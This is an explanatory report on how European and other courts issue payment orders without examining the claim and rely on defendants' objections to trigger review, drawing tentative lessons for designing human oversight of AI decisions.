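# Objection-triggered human review: what mass payment-order procedures teach about AI oversight

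## How a payment order becomes binding when nobody objects

A payment order is a court order to pay a sum of money. The claimant, typically a business with an unpaid invoice, asks for the order, and the court issues it on the claimant's word alone. The order lapses if the defendant, the party to whom it is addressed, objects in time. This is a summary procedure, meaning that the court decides without a full examination of facts and law. Many European countries have a version of it. The German *Mahnverfahren* is among the best known and most heavily used. In 2003 it produced nearly 9.5 million orders, over 90 per cent of them processed by computer, according to Šijanski and Barber's *The German order for payment procedure (Mahnverfahren)*.

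The procedure exists because most people sued over a debt do not dispute it, but are unable or unwilling to pay. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2004)173* (2004) reports that, in the countries that kept full statistics, uncontested claims made up between about 50 and more than 80 per cent of cases before ordinary lower civil courts. A trial in such a case takes up a judge's time without resolving any disagreement. People who design the oversight of AI systems face a related shortage of time, since a system can make far more decisions than anyone can check.

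### An unpaid bill of 600 euros

Suppose a garage repairs a car, bills the owner 600 euros and hears nothing. It applies to the central payment-order court for its part of Germany. On the form, the garage enters the parties' names, the amount and interest, the type of claim, and the court that would hear the case in a full trial, meaning ordinary proceedings in which the claimant must prove the claim before a judge. Šijanski and Barber, writing around 2006, mention that the claimant can describe the claim just by citing a number from a catalogue of 46 standard claims; repayment of a loan is number 4.

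The garage encloses no invoice or signed repair order. According to the official notes to the form, on the North Rhine-Westphalian justice portal justiz.nrw, claimants should leave evidence out because the court would have to send it back unexamined. A program runs some formal checks, and if the form passes, the court issues the order. Nobody carries out a merits check, an examination of whether the claim is justified in fact and law. Section 692 of the German Code of Civil Procedure, in the 2013 translation hosted by the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), requires the order to include a notice to the defendant that the court has not reviewed whether the claimant is entitled to the money.

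Suppose the order reaches the car owner on Monday, 1 June. She has two weeks, until 15 June, to pay or object. An objection is any statement by the affected party that stops the summary decision or sends it to review. German law calls it *Widerspruch* at this stage and *Einspruch* at the next, and other countries call it an opposition or a defence. This report uses "objection" for all of them. If the defendant neither pays nor objects, the outcome is called a default.

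Even if the owner has not objected, the garage still cannot collect the money on 16 June. It must first apply for an enforcement order (*Vollstreckungsbescheid*) and declare whether the owner has paid anything in the meantime. It may not apply before the two weeks are over, and if it has not applied within six months of service, the payment order lapses. The owner can also still object after the two weeks. An objection that arrives on 20 June counts as long as the court has not yet issued the enforcement order, as the German page of the European e-Justice Portal's *European payment order* explains.

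Suppose the garage applies promptly and the enforcement order reaches the owner on 26 June. The order is legally equivalent to a default judgment, so the garage can have her wages attached or send a bailiff. She has a second period of two weeks in which to object, as the Baden-Württemberg justice ministry confirms for the current law (Justizministerium Baden-Württemberg, 2026). In the labour courts this period is one week. An objection in the first period would have prevented enforcement. If she objects in the second, the case goes to trial, but the garage may go on enforcing until the trial court decides. The court can suspend enforcement at her request, generally only if she puts up security. For that reason the North Rhine-Westphalian justice ministry advises people who dispute a claim not to wait for the enforcement order, in its public leaflet *Was Sie über den Mahnbescheid wissen sollten*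 (Justizministerium des Landes Nordrhein-Westfalen, 2009).

If the owner does not object by 10 July, the enforcement order becomes final, with narrow exceptions. By then, 39 days have passed since the owner received the first letter. The garage has made two applications, the owner has done nothing, and no judge has looked at the bill.

### The same bill with an objection

If the owner in the same case instead returns the objection form on 10 June, the court can no longer issue an enforcement order, and it informs the garage that she has objected. She need not give a reason, and a plain letter to the court has the same effect as the form.

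After an objection, the case goes to a judge only if one of the parties applies for a full trial. A cautious claimant makes this request in the original application, in case of an objection. If the garage did not, it must now decide whether 600 euros are worth a lawsuit. According to Šijanski and Barber, a payment order costs half of the statutory court fee and an ordinary action costs three times the full fee, with the half already paid counting towards the total. If neither party applies, the case stops, and the garage has nothing to enforce while the owner has no ruling that she owes nothing.

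If the garage goes on, the payment-order court transfers the case to the trial court that the garage named on its form. The registry there gives the garage two weeks to set out its reasons as it would in an ordinary statement of claim. This is the first time the garage has to explain in any detail what the 600 euros are for, and it will later have to prove it. If it misses the deadline, the court will schedule a hearing only if the owner asks for one. Until the court first hears the owner on the merits, the garage can still withdraw its request for a trial, and the owner can still withdraw her objection.

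After an objection to the enforcement order, by contrast, the court transfers the case on its own initiative, whatever the claimant wants. If the claimant does not give reasons for the claim in time, the presiding judge must schedule a hearing without delay. This is probably because the claimant already holds an enforceable document, which would stay in force if the case stalled.

The North Rhine-Westphalian leaflet describes an invented case in which a furniture shop obtains a payment order for 969.10 euros against a Mr Schneider. He had admired a sofa set there but told the salesman he wanted to think it over, and then bought one elsewhere. The shop delivered the set anyway while he was on holiday, and his mother-in-law, who was minding the house, let the delivery men carry it in. Schneider objects to the order and turns down a settlement at the hearing, so the judge calls the witnesses.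 The salesman recalls an enthusiastic customer, but Mrs Schneider testifies that her husband had asked for time to think, and the judge dismisses the claim. If Schneider had ignored the order, the shop could have had the same claim enforced within weeks on the basis of a form.

### The defendant as the filter

Only Schneider's own reaction separates his case from that of a customer who simply owes the money. The court had the same kind of form in both cases and could not have told them apart. In its memorandum, the European Commission treats this as the core of every payment-order procedure. In an ordinary lawsuit the claimant has to open a contest in front of a judge, but here the person who receives the order has to start one. The French term is *inversion du contentieux*, roughly a reversal of who must bring the dispute. The Commission argues that courts have to separate truly contentious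 cases from the others as early as possible to decide the contentious ones within a reasonable time.

The defendant is well placed to do this job because she knows whether the garage repaired her car and whether she has paid. A judge would need documents and witnesses to find out. If she disputes the bill, she also has a financial reason to say so. Her silence is harder to interpret. The European Commission (2015) writes that payment orders proceed "on the assumption that the claim will not be contested", but an uncontested claim is not necessarily correct. A defendant may keep silent because she agrees, has no money, is frightened of courts or never opened the envelope, and the legal result is the same in each case.

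### Procedures with and without evidence

Germany relies most on this filter, and two other procedures closely resemble the German one. In Poland, a single electronic court in Lublin handles electronic payment orders. Claimants list their supporting documents but attach no files, and defendants can object free of charge, according to gov.pl's *Electronic writ-of-payment proceedings (EPU)*. Omitting the evidence does not guarantee a quick order, since the average wait in Poland was 49 days in 2025, whereas Šijanski and Barber report one or two days for electronic applications in Germany.

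The European order for payment covers cross-border claims within the EU, except in Denmark. Evidence was a contested point in the negotiations. The European Parliament's *European order for payment procedure* file records a compromise that a very large majority of governments could accept: claimants describe their evidence, for example by mentioning an invoice, but need not produce it. Under *Regulation (EC) No 1896/2006 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2006), the court examines the form to decide whether the claim "appears to be founded", and may automate that examination. The claimant must also declare that the information is true to the best of their knowledge and acknowledge that a deliberate falsehood could bring penalties.

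The European procedure has one stage instead of the German procedure's two. If the defendant doesn't object within 30 days, the court declares the order enforceable without a further application. The defendant can then obtain a review only in exceptional cases, such as when the order was served too late through no fault of her own. An objection, which again needs no reasons, moves the case to ordinary proceedings unless the claimant has asked for the case to end if the defendant objects. If the garage's customer had lived in France, the order would have become enforceable the first time she failed to object, but an objection would have led to a trial without anyone having to apply for one.

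Italy and Spain require documents from the claimant. An Italian claimant must supply written proof, and the court issues the order only if it finds the claim well founded. The documents give the claimant a stronger position, and the defendant also has more to do. To object, she must serve a summons on the claimant and state her grounds. According to the Italian page of the European e-Justice Portal, her objection opens a trial but does not necessarily stop the order. While the case is pending, the court may allow the claimant to enforce the order provisionally, for instance when the defendant has no written evidence for her objection.

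Spain accepts papers that the creditor drew up alone, such as invoices and delivery notes, if they are of a kind businesses normally use to record debts. A judge must also check consumer contracts for unfair terms. According to the European e-Justice Portal, the procedure after an objection depends on the sum claimed. The garage's claim for 600 euros would move to a fast-track procedure, and the garage would have ten days to answer the objection in writing. If the sum is above 15,000 euros, the claimant must file a proper claim within a month, or the court dismisses the case and orders the claimant to pay the costs.

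This paperwork weeds out baseless claims. It shows that a creditor sent a bill, but not whether the customer ever agreed to buy. The furniture shop in the German leaflet could probably have satisfied a Spanish court at the first stage, because it had sent an invoice and delivered a sofa to an adult who let it into the house.

England and Wales reach a similar result without a payment order. The claimant begins an ordinary money claim, often online, and the defendant has a limited time to respond. If no response comes, the claimant can ask for a default judgment, which for a fixed sum the court normally enters as an administrative step, without checking the merits. An English court orders payment only after the defendant has failed to answer, whereas a German court issues its order first and then waits for an objection. Objecting also takes more work in England than in Germany, where the car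 owner gets her trial in July simply by asking for it. An English defence has to say why the defendant disputes the claim, and someone who wants to reopen a properly entered default judgment must generally show a real prospect of defending the claim or some other good reason.

### Contested decisions by AI systems

AI oversight is how people monitor, approve, correct or stop what an AI system decides or does. One part of it is escalation, which means passing an individual decision or proposed action to a human for judgment. Escalation may happen because the system reports low confidence, a second program flags something odd, or a fixed rule selects all decisions above a certain sum. The German payment-order software has such a rule and hands unusually large claims to a court officer. The person affected by a decision can also trigger escalation by objecting, and payment orders depend chiefly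 on this trigger.

The comparison with AI oversight is an inference from the structure of the procedures, since the statutes and official guides on payment orders were written for debt collection and do not discuss AI. An organisation might choose a similar structure for a system that refuses refunds or cuts off benefits. The system would decide and notify the affected person, and the decision would become final unless that person objected, in which case a human would review it. This saves labour only if few people object, and it protects people only if those who receive wrong decisions are among them. Payment orders have worked this way for decades and in very large numbers, which makes them useful for studying whether an organisation can reserve human attention for contested AI decisions without letting too many wrong ones stand.

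## Issuing an order without judging the claim

German payment-order courts check the form of every application but not the underlying debt. *Die maschinelle Bearbeitung der gerichtlichen Mahnverfahren* (2014), a brochure from the Koordinierungsstelle für das automatisierte Mahnverfahren, which coordinates the software for the German states, describes a program that tests each application for completeness, admissibility and, as far as the entries alone allow, correctness. Paper forms usually go to a scanner or a typist without a court officer reading them first.

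### What the program checks

Šijanski and Barber divide the examination into three parts. The program first checks the conditions for bringing any case, such as whether a company has named a proper representative, and the special conditions for payment orders, such as a claim in euros. It then checks whether the application has reached the right court, and finally whether the entries meet the statutory requirements of form and content. Claimants who apply online go through many of these checks earlier, because the website checks each entry as they make it, then the finished application against more than 2,000 permutations.

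The garage enters catalogue number 26 for its 600-euro repair bill, along with the invoice's date and number. The program most often finds clerical mistakes, such as postcodes that do not match towns, company names without a legal form, and rent claims without the flat's address. When it finds a mistake, it sends the claimant a letter with a prepared reply form and holds the case until an answer arrives.

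A few tests come closer to the substance of the claim. The program refuses to issue an order if the claimant asks for more interest than German law allows. It also compares amounts with preset thresholds and passes sums well above the average to a *Rechtspfleger*, a court officer with legal training who is not a judge. Claimants who enter unusually high expenses must supply specific proof of them.

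All these tests compare one entry with another, or with a rule or an average. They will catch a garage that mistypes a postcode or charges too much interest. But a garage that never repaired the car can fill in the form as well as one that did, so an invented claim can pass every test.

### How Germany gave up the merits check

Until 1977, German courts made a limited check of the substance of a claim before issuing an order. They asked whether the alleged facts, if true, would justify the demand. German lawyers call this a check of *Schlüssigkeit*, roughly conclusiveness. The court accepted the alleged facts without verifying them. The furniture shop that wanted 969.10 euros from Mr Schneider could have passed the check by alleging a sale and a delivery.

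The legal affairs committee of the German parliament justified the reform by pointing to the growing number of lawsuits, which burdened the courts and often made cases last too long (Deutscher Bundestag, *Bericht und Antrag des Rechtsausschusses*, 1976). According to the summary printed with the bill, its two aims for payment orders were to make automatic data processing possible and to protect debtors better. The new rules took effect on 1 July 1977, six months later than first planned, as proposed in the *Ergänzung des Antrags des Ausschusses nach Artikel 77 des Grundgesetzes* (Deutscher Bundestag, 1976). Dropping the check probably made automation feasible, because a computer of the 1970s could compare codes, dates and sums but could not judge whether a written account of a transaction amounted to a legal claim.

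Members of parliament saw that dishonest claimants might exploit the change. When they passed the law in June 1976, they asked the government to report after three years on whether the change made a new criminal offence necessary. The German federal government (Bundesregierung) answered in its *Bericht über die Frage der Notwendigkeit der Einführung eines neuen Straftatbestandes* (1980).

The most important substitute for the old check was a compulsory declaration that claimants had already delivered what they owed in return for the money, or that they owed nothing. Under the old rules they could avoid the subject. The Bundesregierung considered the declaration an improvement on the old check, partly because claimants who could not answer truthfully would stay away from the procedure. Claimants also had to sign by hand instead of using a stamp, which was supposed to remind them of their responsibility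 under the law on fraud. They could no longer apply for the payment order and the enforcement order together, a practice that had led courts to issue enforcement orders without asking whether the debtor had paid in the meantime. All these rules rely on the claimant's honesty or fear of prosecution to replace some of the court's own reading of the claim.

Some courts soon noticed that claimants in several large cities, especially those who used the procedure regularly, had started adding unfounded or inflated extras to their claims. They demanded lump sums for "collection costs", interest on interest, or default interest from the date of the invoice, when the customer could not yet have been late. The German federal government attributed this to uncertainty over whether courts still had the right to question claimants, and insisted that they did. If the claimant's own entries raise obvious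 doubts, the court must ask about them, and it must reject the doubtful claim as a whole if the claimant cannot dispel them.

By the end of 1979, only a few courts still saw more inflated extra charges than before the reform. The state justice ministries had reported just eight criminal investigations of abuse and, as far as they could tell, no convictions, so the government decided against creating a new criminal offence. The small number of investigations is weak evidence that claimants were honest, because a court that does not examine claims will rarely notice a false one. Some ministries also thought that intent would be impossible to prove.

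While the government was writing its report, the local court in Stuttgart was testing machine processing on a large scale. Regular operation began there on 1 October 1982, and the automated procedure has covered all the German states since 1 January 2009. According to the project report *Modernisierung Online-Mahnverfahren* (Statistisches Landesamt Baden-Württemberg, 2024), the Stuttgart court alone has handled about 30 million procedures this way. On average, 42 days pass between the application and the enforcement order.

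The German federal government expected the software to catch inflated extra charges more effectively than even a strict human examiner could. This is plausible for interest and standard costs, since a program can compare every figure with the legal limit. Automation also meant that creditors no longer drafted the court orders. Previously, they had submitted sets of carbon-copy forms with the court's order already filled in, and the courts could not have handled the workload without this help.

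### Claims that stay out of the procedure

German law excludes some claims from the payment-order procedure, including those from consumer loans with an interest rate more than 12 percentage points above the base rate, an official reference rate, as the European e-Justice Portal set out in September 2025. A loan that expensive may be void because it exploits the borrower. But the borrower is unlikely to know this, and an order she did not object to would make the debt enforceable anyway. Parliament added the rule after lenders had used payment orders to collect on extortionate loans. The court asks lenders for the contract date and the effective annual rate, which a program can compare with the limit, but this check works only if the lender enters the true rate.

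Claimants also cannot use the procedure until they have delivered what the defendant is supposed to pay for. Without this rule, the garage could demand its 600 euros before starting the repair, collect the money on an uncontested order, and then do the work badly or not at all. The compulsory declaration of 1977 is meant to enforce this rule.

A claimant who does not know the defendant's address must also bring an ordinary lawsuit instead of seeking a payment order. The court can then serve documents by public notice, which the defendant will hardly ever see. A payment order served this way would become binding because someone who had never heard of it did not object. The defendant may be just as absent from an ordinary lawsuit, but a German judge may enter a default judgment only if the facts the claimant alleges would justify the claim. The payment-order courts gave up essentially the same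 check in 1977.

*Regulation (EC) No 1896/2006 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, which created the European order for payment, has no interest-rate limit like the German one, but it excludes most claims that do not arise from a contract, unless the defendant has admitted the debt or the parties have agreed on it. Someone who wants compensation for a car accident can enter catalogue number 29 on the German form, but would normally have to sue if the case crossed a border. The exclusion makes sense because the parties to an accident often disagree about fault and the amount of the damage. The regulation also rules out service without proof of receipt if the defendant's address is uncertain.

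Article 7 of the European regulation requires a description of the claim, which gives the court more information than the catalogue number on a German application. Article 8 requires the court to examine whether the claim appears to be founded, which German courts no longer do. If only part of the claim meets the requirements, the court can offer the claimant an order for that part, whereas a German court rejects the whole application. But the court sees only the form, and if a program merely compared the entries, the European check would probably be close to the German one.

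Since 2013, Poland's electronic court in Lublin has been able to accept only claims that fell due within the three years before filing. Three years is the usual limitation period for business claims in Poland, after which a debtor can refuse to pay. When the rule was introduced, courts considered expiry only if the debtor raised it, so a bulk claimant could buy expired debts cheaply and count on debtors not knowing they had a defence. A program can apply the three-year rule by subtracting one date from another. But the rule is crude, because some debts expire sooner. A trader's claim for the price of goods, for example, has a basic limitation period of two years.

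In these cases, a defendant's silence is weak evidence that she agrees with the claim. She may not have received the order, or may not know the law that would protect her. Similar exclusions might suit an AI system whose decisions stand unless someone objects, although this is an inference from rules that concern only debts. The organisation using the system could identify in advance the types of decision that affected people are unlikely to notice or understand, and send those to a human without waiting for an objection.

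### Consumers who do not object

Even outside the excluded categories, a consumer's silence may mean that she does not know her rights. The Court of Justice of the European Union has repeatedly addressed this problem in cases about the 1993 directive on unfair terms in consumer contracts. Under the directive, an unfair term does not bind the consumer. A term is unfair if the parties did not negotiate it individually and, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance to the consumer's disadvantage. The Court has long held that because consumers have less bargaining power and knowledge than businesses, judges must look for such terms on their own initiative, which they cannot do if nobody examines the payment order.

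In *Banco Español de Crédito* (2012), Joaquín Calderón Camino had borrowed 30,000 euros to buy a car. The contract set late-payment interest at 29 per cent. When the bank applied for a payment order, a court near Barcelona decided on its own initiative that this rate was unfair and cut it to 19 per cent. The bank appealed because Spanish law did not allow the court to examine the term unless the borrower objected.

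The Court of Justice ruled that a judge who already has the necessary facts and legal material must be able to assess such a term even if the consumer does not object. It saw a significant risk that consumers would not object because the deadline was short, a lawsuit might cost too much compared with the debt, they did not know their rights, or the application might contain too little information. The judge had to disregard the term and could not lower the rate to 19 per cent instead. If courts only reduced unfair terms to a reasonable level, lenders would lose little by trying them.

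This ruling applied to courts that had the relevant papers. In *Profi Credit Polska* (2018), the Polish court had only a promissory note. The borrower had signed it blank as security for a consumer loan, and the lender had filled in the amount later. Under Polish law the judge could check whether the note was formally valid, but had no access to the loan contract. To object, the borrower had to set out his arguments and evidence within two weeks and pay three quarters of the court fee. The Court held that the judge must be able to examine the loan terms unless the rules on objecting adequately protect the consumer's rights. It found that the Polish rules did not, because they made objecting too hard.

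The case concerned a different Polish procedure from the electronic one in Lublin, where objecting is free. It links the depth of the check before an order to the difficulty of objecting to it, which a designer might otherwise treat separately. By inference, the more an organisation asks of people who want to object when its AI system refuses a refund, the more it should check before the refusal goes out.

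In *Bondora* (2019), the argument arose over the European order for payment. An Estonian lender had applied for orders against two consumers in Spain, and the Spanish courts asked for the loan contracts. The lender refused, relying on a Spanish rule that the European procedure required no documents. The Court of Justice decided that judges may ask for the contract terms themselves, not just a description of them, so that they can check them on their own initiative, and that national law may not prevent this.

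*SPV Project 1503* (2022) concerned Italian payment orders that had become final because the debtors had not objected. Under Italian law, a final order implicitly settled that the contract terms were valid, even if no judge had considered them. The Court of Justice held that the judge enforcing the order must still be able to examine the terms, even where the debtor had not realised, when the order became final, that he counted as a consumer.

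A serious counterargument is that a defendant who can stop an order without giving reasons already has a simple remedy, and that a legal system needs final decisions. In *Asturcom* (2009), the Court had accepted that judges do not have to make up fully for a consumer's total inertia. This argument is stronger where objecting is easy and the consumer understands what is at stake, but ordinary borrowers have difficulty recognising an unfair term. The garage's customer knows whether her car was repaired but may not know whether the late-payment interest in the small print is lawful.

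None of these cases came from Germany. The debtor's right to object without paying a fee or giving reasons would help to defend the German procedure under *Profi Credit Polska*. The procedure is harder to reconcile with *SPV Project 1503*, because a German enforcement order can become final without a judge ever seeing the contract.

### The time it takes to read a contract

A German court must process an automated application by the next working day. It could not do this if it first had to request a contract, wait for it and read it. If the request added two weeks, the average of 42 days in Stuttgart would grow by a third. The European regulation allows more time, normally 30 days, for issuing an order. That limit excludes the time the claimant takes to complete the application, so a request for missing information can lengthen a case without causing the court to miss the limit.

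Examining the contracts would also take considerable work. The state of Baden-Württemberg received about 337,000 applications in 2023, according to the Statistisches Landesamt Baden-Württemberg, and court staff take about seven minutes to type a single paper form into the system. Spending the same time on a contract for each application would require more than 39,000 extra working hours a year, or roughly 25 full-time employees. This is only a rough illustration, because many of the claims do not involve consumers, while a proper legal examination could take much longer than seven minutes.

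Bulk claimants often use the same standard contract thousands of times, so a court could examine the template once and reuse the result. It could also check a random sample. Software that reads contracts might save even more time, but German claimants are not currently allowed to attach any documents.

Leaving out the check can also cause delays later. After *SPV Project 1503*, Italy's highest civil court ruled in 2023 that a judge who issues a payment order against a consumer must examine the contract terms, give brief reasons and warn the consumer what happens if she does not object. If the first judge failed to do this, the enforcement judge must examine the terms, and the consumer gets 40 days to bring a late objection about them. A creditor who obtained an order quickly may have to argue about the contract after enforcement has begun.

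## Notice, silence and the objection

The garage's customer can contest the 600-euro bill only if the payment order reaches her and she understands it in time to answer.

### The German objection form

When the German parliament dropped the check of the claim's substance in 1976, it also changed the forms sent to defendants. Until then, creditors had designed these forms themselves. According to the federal government, many had used typography and unauthorised notes to stress the demand for payment, as well as legal terms that debtors did not know. From 1977 everyone had to use the same official forms, with the instructions for defendants in bold so that nobody would overlook them.

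The court now had to enclose a form for objecting. Before the reform, a defendant had to work out how to write an objection, and many believed they had to justify it. The new instructions made clear that an objection needed no reasons. A defendant who had trouble writing could have any local court fill in the form for her, which mattered because the issuing court might be far away.

The same reform introduced the notice that the court has not examined the claim. The government wanted the notice to correct a widespread belief among inexperienced defendants that the court had already formed an opinion. A defendant who believes a judge has found against her has little reason to object.

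Defendants also got more time to object. The first period had usually been one week, but in individual cases it could be three days or even 24 hours. Parliament set it at two weeks for the ordinary courts and extended the second period, after the enforcement order, from one week to two. The enforcement order now came with instructions on where, how and by when to object, which defendants had not previously received at this stage.

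The government wanted to discourage unfounded objections. The form carried a prominent warning to defendants to consider carefully whether they were in the right and, if necessary, to see a lawyer. The longer deadline was meant to help too, since a defendant with time to get advice is less likely to contest a justified claim and run up the costs of a trial.

The government wrote in two footnotes to its 1980 report that the number of objections had since risen, which it took as a sign that defendants were less afraid of dealing with the court. It also reported that claimants gave up after an objection considerably more often than before, in some places twice as often, while the total number of civil trials had not noticeably grown. Most of the additional objections therefore seem to have stopped claims without leading to trials.

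This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence. The report contains no figures for the objections themselves, and the same reform had abolished the check of the claim's substance. As a result, more weak claims may have reached defendants, who would then have had more to object to even with the old forms. Claimants may also have dropped valid claims because a lawsuit over 600 euros was not worth the trouble. But a creditor with good evidence and a solvent customer has a reason to continue, so some of the abandoned claims were probably weak ones that would have become enforceable under the old rules.

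### Objecting in four systems

Poland's electronic court and the European order for payment also let defendants object without giving reasons. A Polish court leaflet, *Elektroniczne Postępowanie Upominawcze*, offers a model sentence to which defendants need only add the order's date and file number. But some procedural points, such as an agreement to take disputes to arbitration, have to be in the objection, or the defendant loses the right to raise them. Defendants can object on paper or on the court's website, where the form takes up to a dozen or so minutes according to gov.pl, compared with about 30 for the claim.

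For cross-border claims, Article 16 of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 1896/2006* (2006) requires the court to supply the order with an objection form, which the defendant has to sign to object.

An English defendant has 14 days from service of the details of the claim to file a defence, or 28 if she first sends the court an acknowledgement. The English requirement to give reasons helps the claimant and the judge learn early what the dispute is about. In Germany they may know only that the garage's customer disagrees. But a person who does not owe the money may still find it hard to write a defence, and if she gives up, the claimant wins.

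| | Germany | Poland's electronic court | European order | England and Wales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | Post, with an official record; the letterbox is enough if nobody answers | Post, with a code for viewing the order online | National methods that meet the regulation's minimum standards | Usually post, to the home or last known address |
| Time to object | Two weeks, and two more after the enforcement order | Two weeks | 30 days | 14 days, or 28 with an acknowledgement |
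| Form | Enclosed form or plain letter | Letter or online form | Enclosed form | Defence on paper or online |
| Reasons | None | None, apart from some procedural points | None | Required |
| Fee for objecting | None | None | National law decides | None for a defence |
| After a missed deadline | Late objection if the defendant was not at fault | Late objection if the defendant was not at fault | Review in exceptional cases | Application to set the judgment aside |

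Since February 2020, the Polish electronic court has closed the case when a defendant objects, instead of passing it to the defendant's local court. In *Electronic Writ Proceedings*, Szczekocki and Kowalski (2025) explain that the claimant must then file a new lawsuit with evidence and pay the full fee, which is four times what the electronic court charges. They find it hard to see a rational reason for this change, which slows debt recovery and gives the ordinary courts extra work. But the change makes a free objection more powerful for a defendant who faces a doubtful claim, because the claimant has to decide again whether the money is worth suing for.

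### Orders that go to the wrong address

None of these rules helps a defendant who does not receive the order. The court usually gets her address from the claimant, who may have recorded it years earlier, when she signed the contract. Many people move in the meantime. A claimant has little incentive to look for the new address if an order sent to the old one becomes binding when nobody answers.

If the law required every defendant to take the letter in person, debtors could avoid an order by not opening the door. German postal workers may leave it in the letterbox, and it counts as served from that day. If Mr Schneider's payment order had arrived while he was on holiday, as the unwanted sofa did, he could have lost much of his two weeks to object before he saw it.

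Polish law long went further and let courts treat a registered letter as delivered if the addressee did not collect it from the post office after two notices. This is called deemed delivery, and it applied equally to a debtor who was hiding from her creditors and one who had moved to another city. A reform in November 2019 limited deemed delivery in ordinary lawsuits. If a defendant doesn't collect the first letter containing the claim, the claimant must now generally send a bailiff to deliver it or find out where she lives, and has two months to do so.

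In the electronic procedure, the court may order the claimant to supply the defendant's current address within seven days and may cancel the payment order if none arrives. Szczekocki and Kowalski consider this deadline completely wrong. They write that most claimants do not know the new address, that a municipal office may legally take a month or two to answer an enquiry, and that the tax and social insurance authorities usually refuse. They suggest either extending the deadline to up to two months or letting the claimant ask the court to find the address. Having the court search seems better for both sides, since it can consult official registers more easily than a private company can. For now, the strict deadline at least means that the claimant, rather than the absent defendant, bears the consequences of a missing address.

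New York had a more serious problem. Claimants there hire private process servers, who swear in writing that they have handed over the lawsuit papers. Some servers threw the papers away and swore to it anyway, a practice American lawyers call "sewer service". In *Sykes v. Mel S. Harris and Associates* (2015), a federal appeals court let a group of New Yorkers bring a class action against a debt buyer, a law firm and a process-serving company, which they accused of obtaining default judgments in this way. The servers' records put the same person in two or more places at the same time on hundreds of occasions. A program that compared the sworn statements could have detected these conflicts, which a clerk checking each statement separately would have missed.

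Disputes over delivery also occur where nobody has proved fraud. For *Six Practical Ways Courts Can Reduce Default Judgments in Debt Collection Cases*, Karbeling and Hemmons (2023) read a Philadelphia court's records of every request to reopen a default judgment that it ruled on in 2022. The most common explanation for missing the hearing was that the papers or the hearing notice had never arrived. The rules sometimes allow a server to leave the papers with someone other than the defendant, but the servers' sworn statements often omitted that person's name or relationship to the defendant. People who want to reopen a case have a reason to say they never heard of it, so these records cannot establish how often delivery failed. But because the statements were so incomplete, the court would often have been unable to tell whether the papers had reached the defendant.

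### Why defendants do not answer

Many silent defendants agree with the claim. If the garage's customer knows that she owes 600 euros, an objection gains her little but time, and a trial would add to her debt. Studies of people who ask to reopen their cases rarely include defendants like her, because she has no reason to ask. These studies are therefore useful for learning how people who disagree with a claim come to stay silent, but they provide very little evidence of how often this happens.

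Other defendants do not understand what is happening. Some of the Philadelphia defendants had not realised from the form that they were supposed to come to a hearing, or thought it needed no response. Some believed they had already settled with the collector, and others wrote that the collector had told them they didn't have to attend. Many debts are also sold before anyone sues. According to consumer advocates in GBH News' *Placeholder attorneys fuel unfair debt wins in Mass. courts, new report finds* (2026), defendants may ignore a lawsuit because they do not recognise the name of the company that bought the debt.

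Knowing the name of the next step is not enough either. The advocacy group Texas Appleseed (2023) gave volunteers the papers from a debt lawsuit and asked what the defendant should do. Although 77 per cent knew she had to file an answer, they could not explain what that meant. A plain-language letter raised the share who could identify the right court from 37 to 77 per cent. The volunteers also understood that the answer was due within 14 days, but remained confused about the date of service, from which a defendant has to count.

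Fear probably keeps some people silent even when they understand the papers. *Drawn to Action* (The Practice, 2017) reports that researchers at Harvard's Access to Justice Lab interviewed debt defendants in Boston and concluded that most stayed away from court because they were overwhelmed, misinformed or confused. *Engaging Financially Distressed Consumers*, an article on the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston's website, offers the plausible hypothesis that feelings of threat and impending disaster make it harder for people to solve problems, and that this might explain why so many defendants do nothing.

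Answering can also require money and time. California charges defendants a fee to file an answer. In Raba and Jimenez's Public Citizen study of 2.2 million court records from 16 Californian counties, 90 per cent of debt cases ended without the defendant taking part. The fee probably does not fully explain this, since silence is also common where answering is free. In Philadelphia, a defendant without a car may need an hour and a half to reach the only courthouse that hears these cases, and some defendants who missed their hearings blamed traffic, parking, illness or work.

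Shortening the journey does not necessarily bring many more people to court. In 2017 Los Angeles County went from eight to eleven courthouses hearing eviction cases, which left some tenants closer to their court and others further away. *Eviction Reduction via Court Policy?*, from the blog counterfictionals, compared default evictions at addresses where the distance had changed with those at addresses where it had not. Most of the estimated effects were statistically insignificant, and even the largest values compatible with the data were small. The change was moderate, however, so closing most of a county's courthouses might still matter. Defendants who can object by post, as in Germany and Poland, do not have to travel at this stage.

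### Experiments with letters and text messages

If all silent defendants agreed with the claims against them, a better letter would not make them respond. Greiner and Matthews (2015), in *The Problem of Default, Part I*, tested this with people sued over debts in the Boston Municipal Court. The experiment began after volunteer lawyers offering free help outside the courtroom outnumbered their clients three to one because so few defendants came.

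Greiner and Matthews randomly divided defendants into three groups:

- The control group received no extra mail.
- The second group received a letter from the volunteer lawyers' organisation, three copies of an answer form with boxes to tick, envelopes addressed to the court and the claimant's lawyer, a map to the courthouse and a sticky note for the calendar.
- The third group received the same package with stamps on the envelopes. The day before, they also got a postcard on which a cartoon figure called Blob announced that help was on the way.

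Defendants in both groups that received mail were about twice as likely as the control group to file an answer, and about twice as likely to attend the first hearing. The stamps and the postcard made no statistically significant difference. Because both groups received the form, the letter and the envelopes, the experiment cannot show which of these mattered most.

Chance decided who received a package, so defendants with good and bad defences should have been spread evenly among the groups. The extra responses must therefore have come from people who would otherwise have stayed silent for a reason that a letter and a form could overcome. Some may have owed the money and only wanted to negotiate instalments, so a response does not prove that the claim was wrong. But these people were willing to take part, and without the package the court would have treated them like everyone else who did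 not answer.

Like the envelope that German courts have sent since 1977, the Boston package contains a ready-made form and simple instructions. The experiment therefore lends some support to the German government's belief that such a form leads more people to object, which the government could not test against a control group. In The Pew Charitable Trusts' *Study of Debt Collection Lawsuits in California Shows Reforms' Impact* (2023), only 8.8 per cent of defendants filed an answer. Even if a similar package doubled that rate, more than four in five would still not respond.

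*How to Communicate the Nudge* (2021) reports a much larger experiment in Israel that compared ways of delivering the same message. Cohen and Bar-Gill studied 36,362 cases with the government agency that collects most debts there. The agency normally sends debtors a registered letter that lists ways to pay and mentions that they can challenge the debt. The researchers wrote a simpler version and delivered it to different groups by telephone, ordinary mail, text message or video message. Some people who got a text or video also got a reminder 20 days later.

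Text and video messages made debtors 20 to 30 per cent more likely to pay at least something or otherwise get the case closed than the standard notice alone did. Letters and phone calls with similar content had less effect. Video messages worked no better than text messages, which were the most cost-effective option. Debtors who received a text or video message were also 20 to 30 per cent less likely to visit the agency's offices, probably because they no longer had to go there for information.

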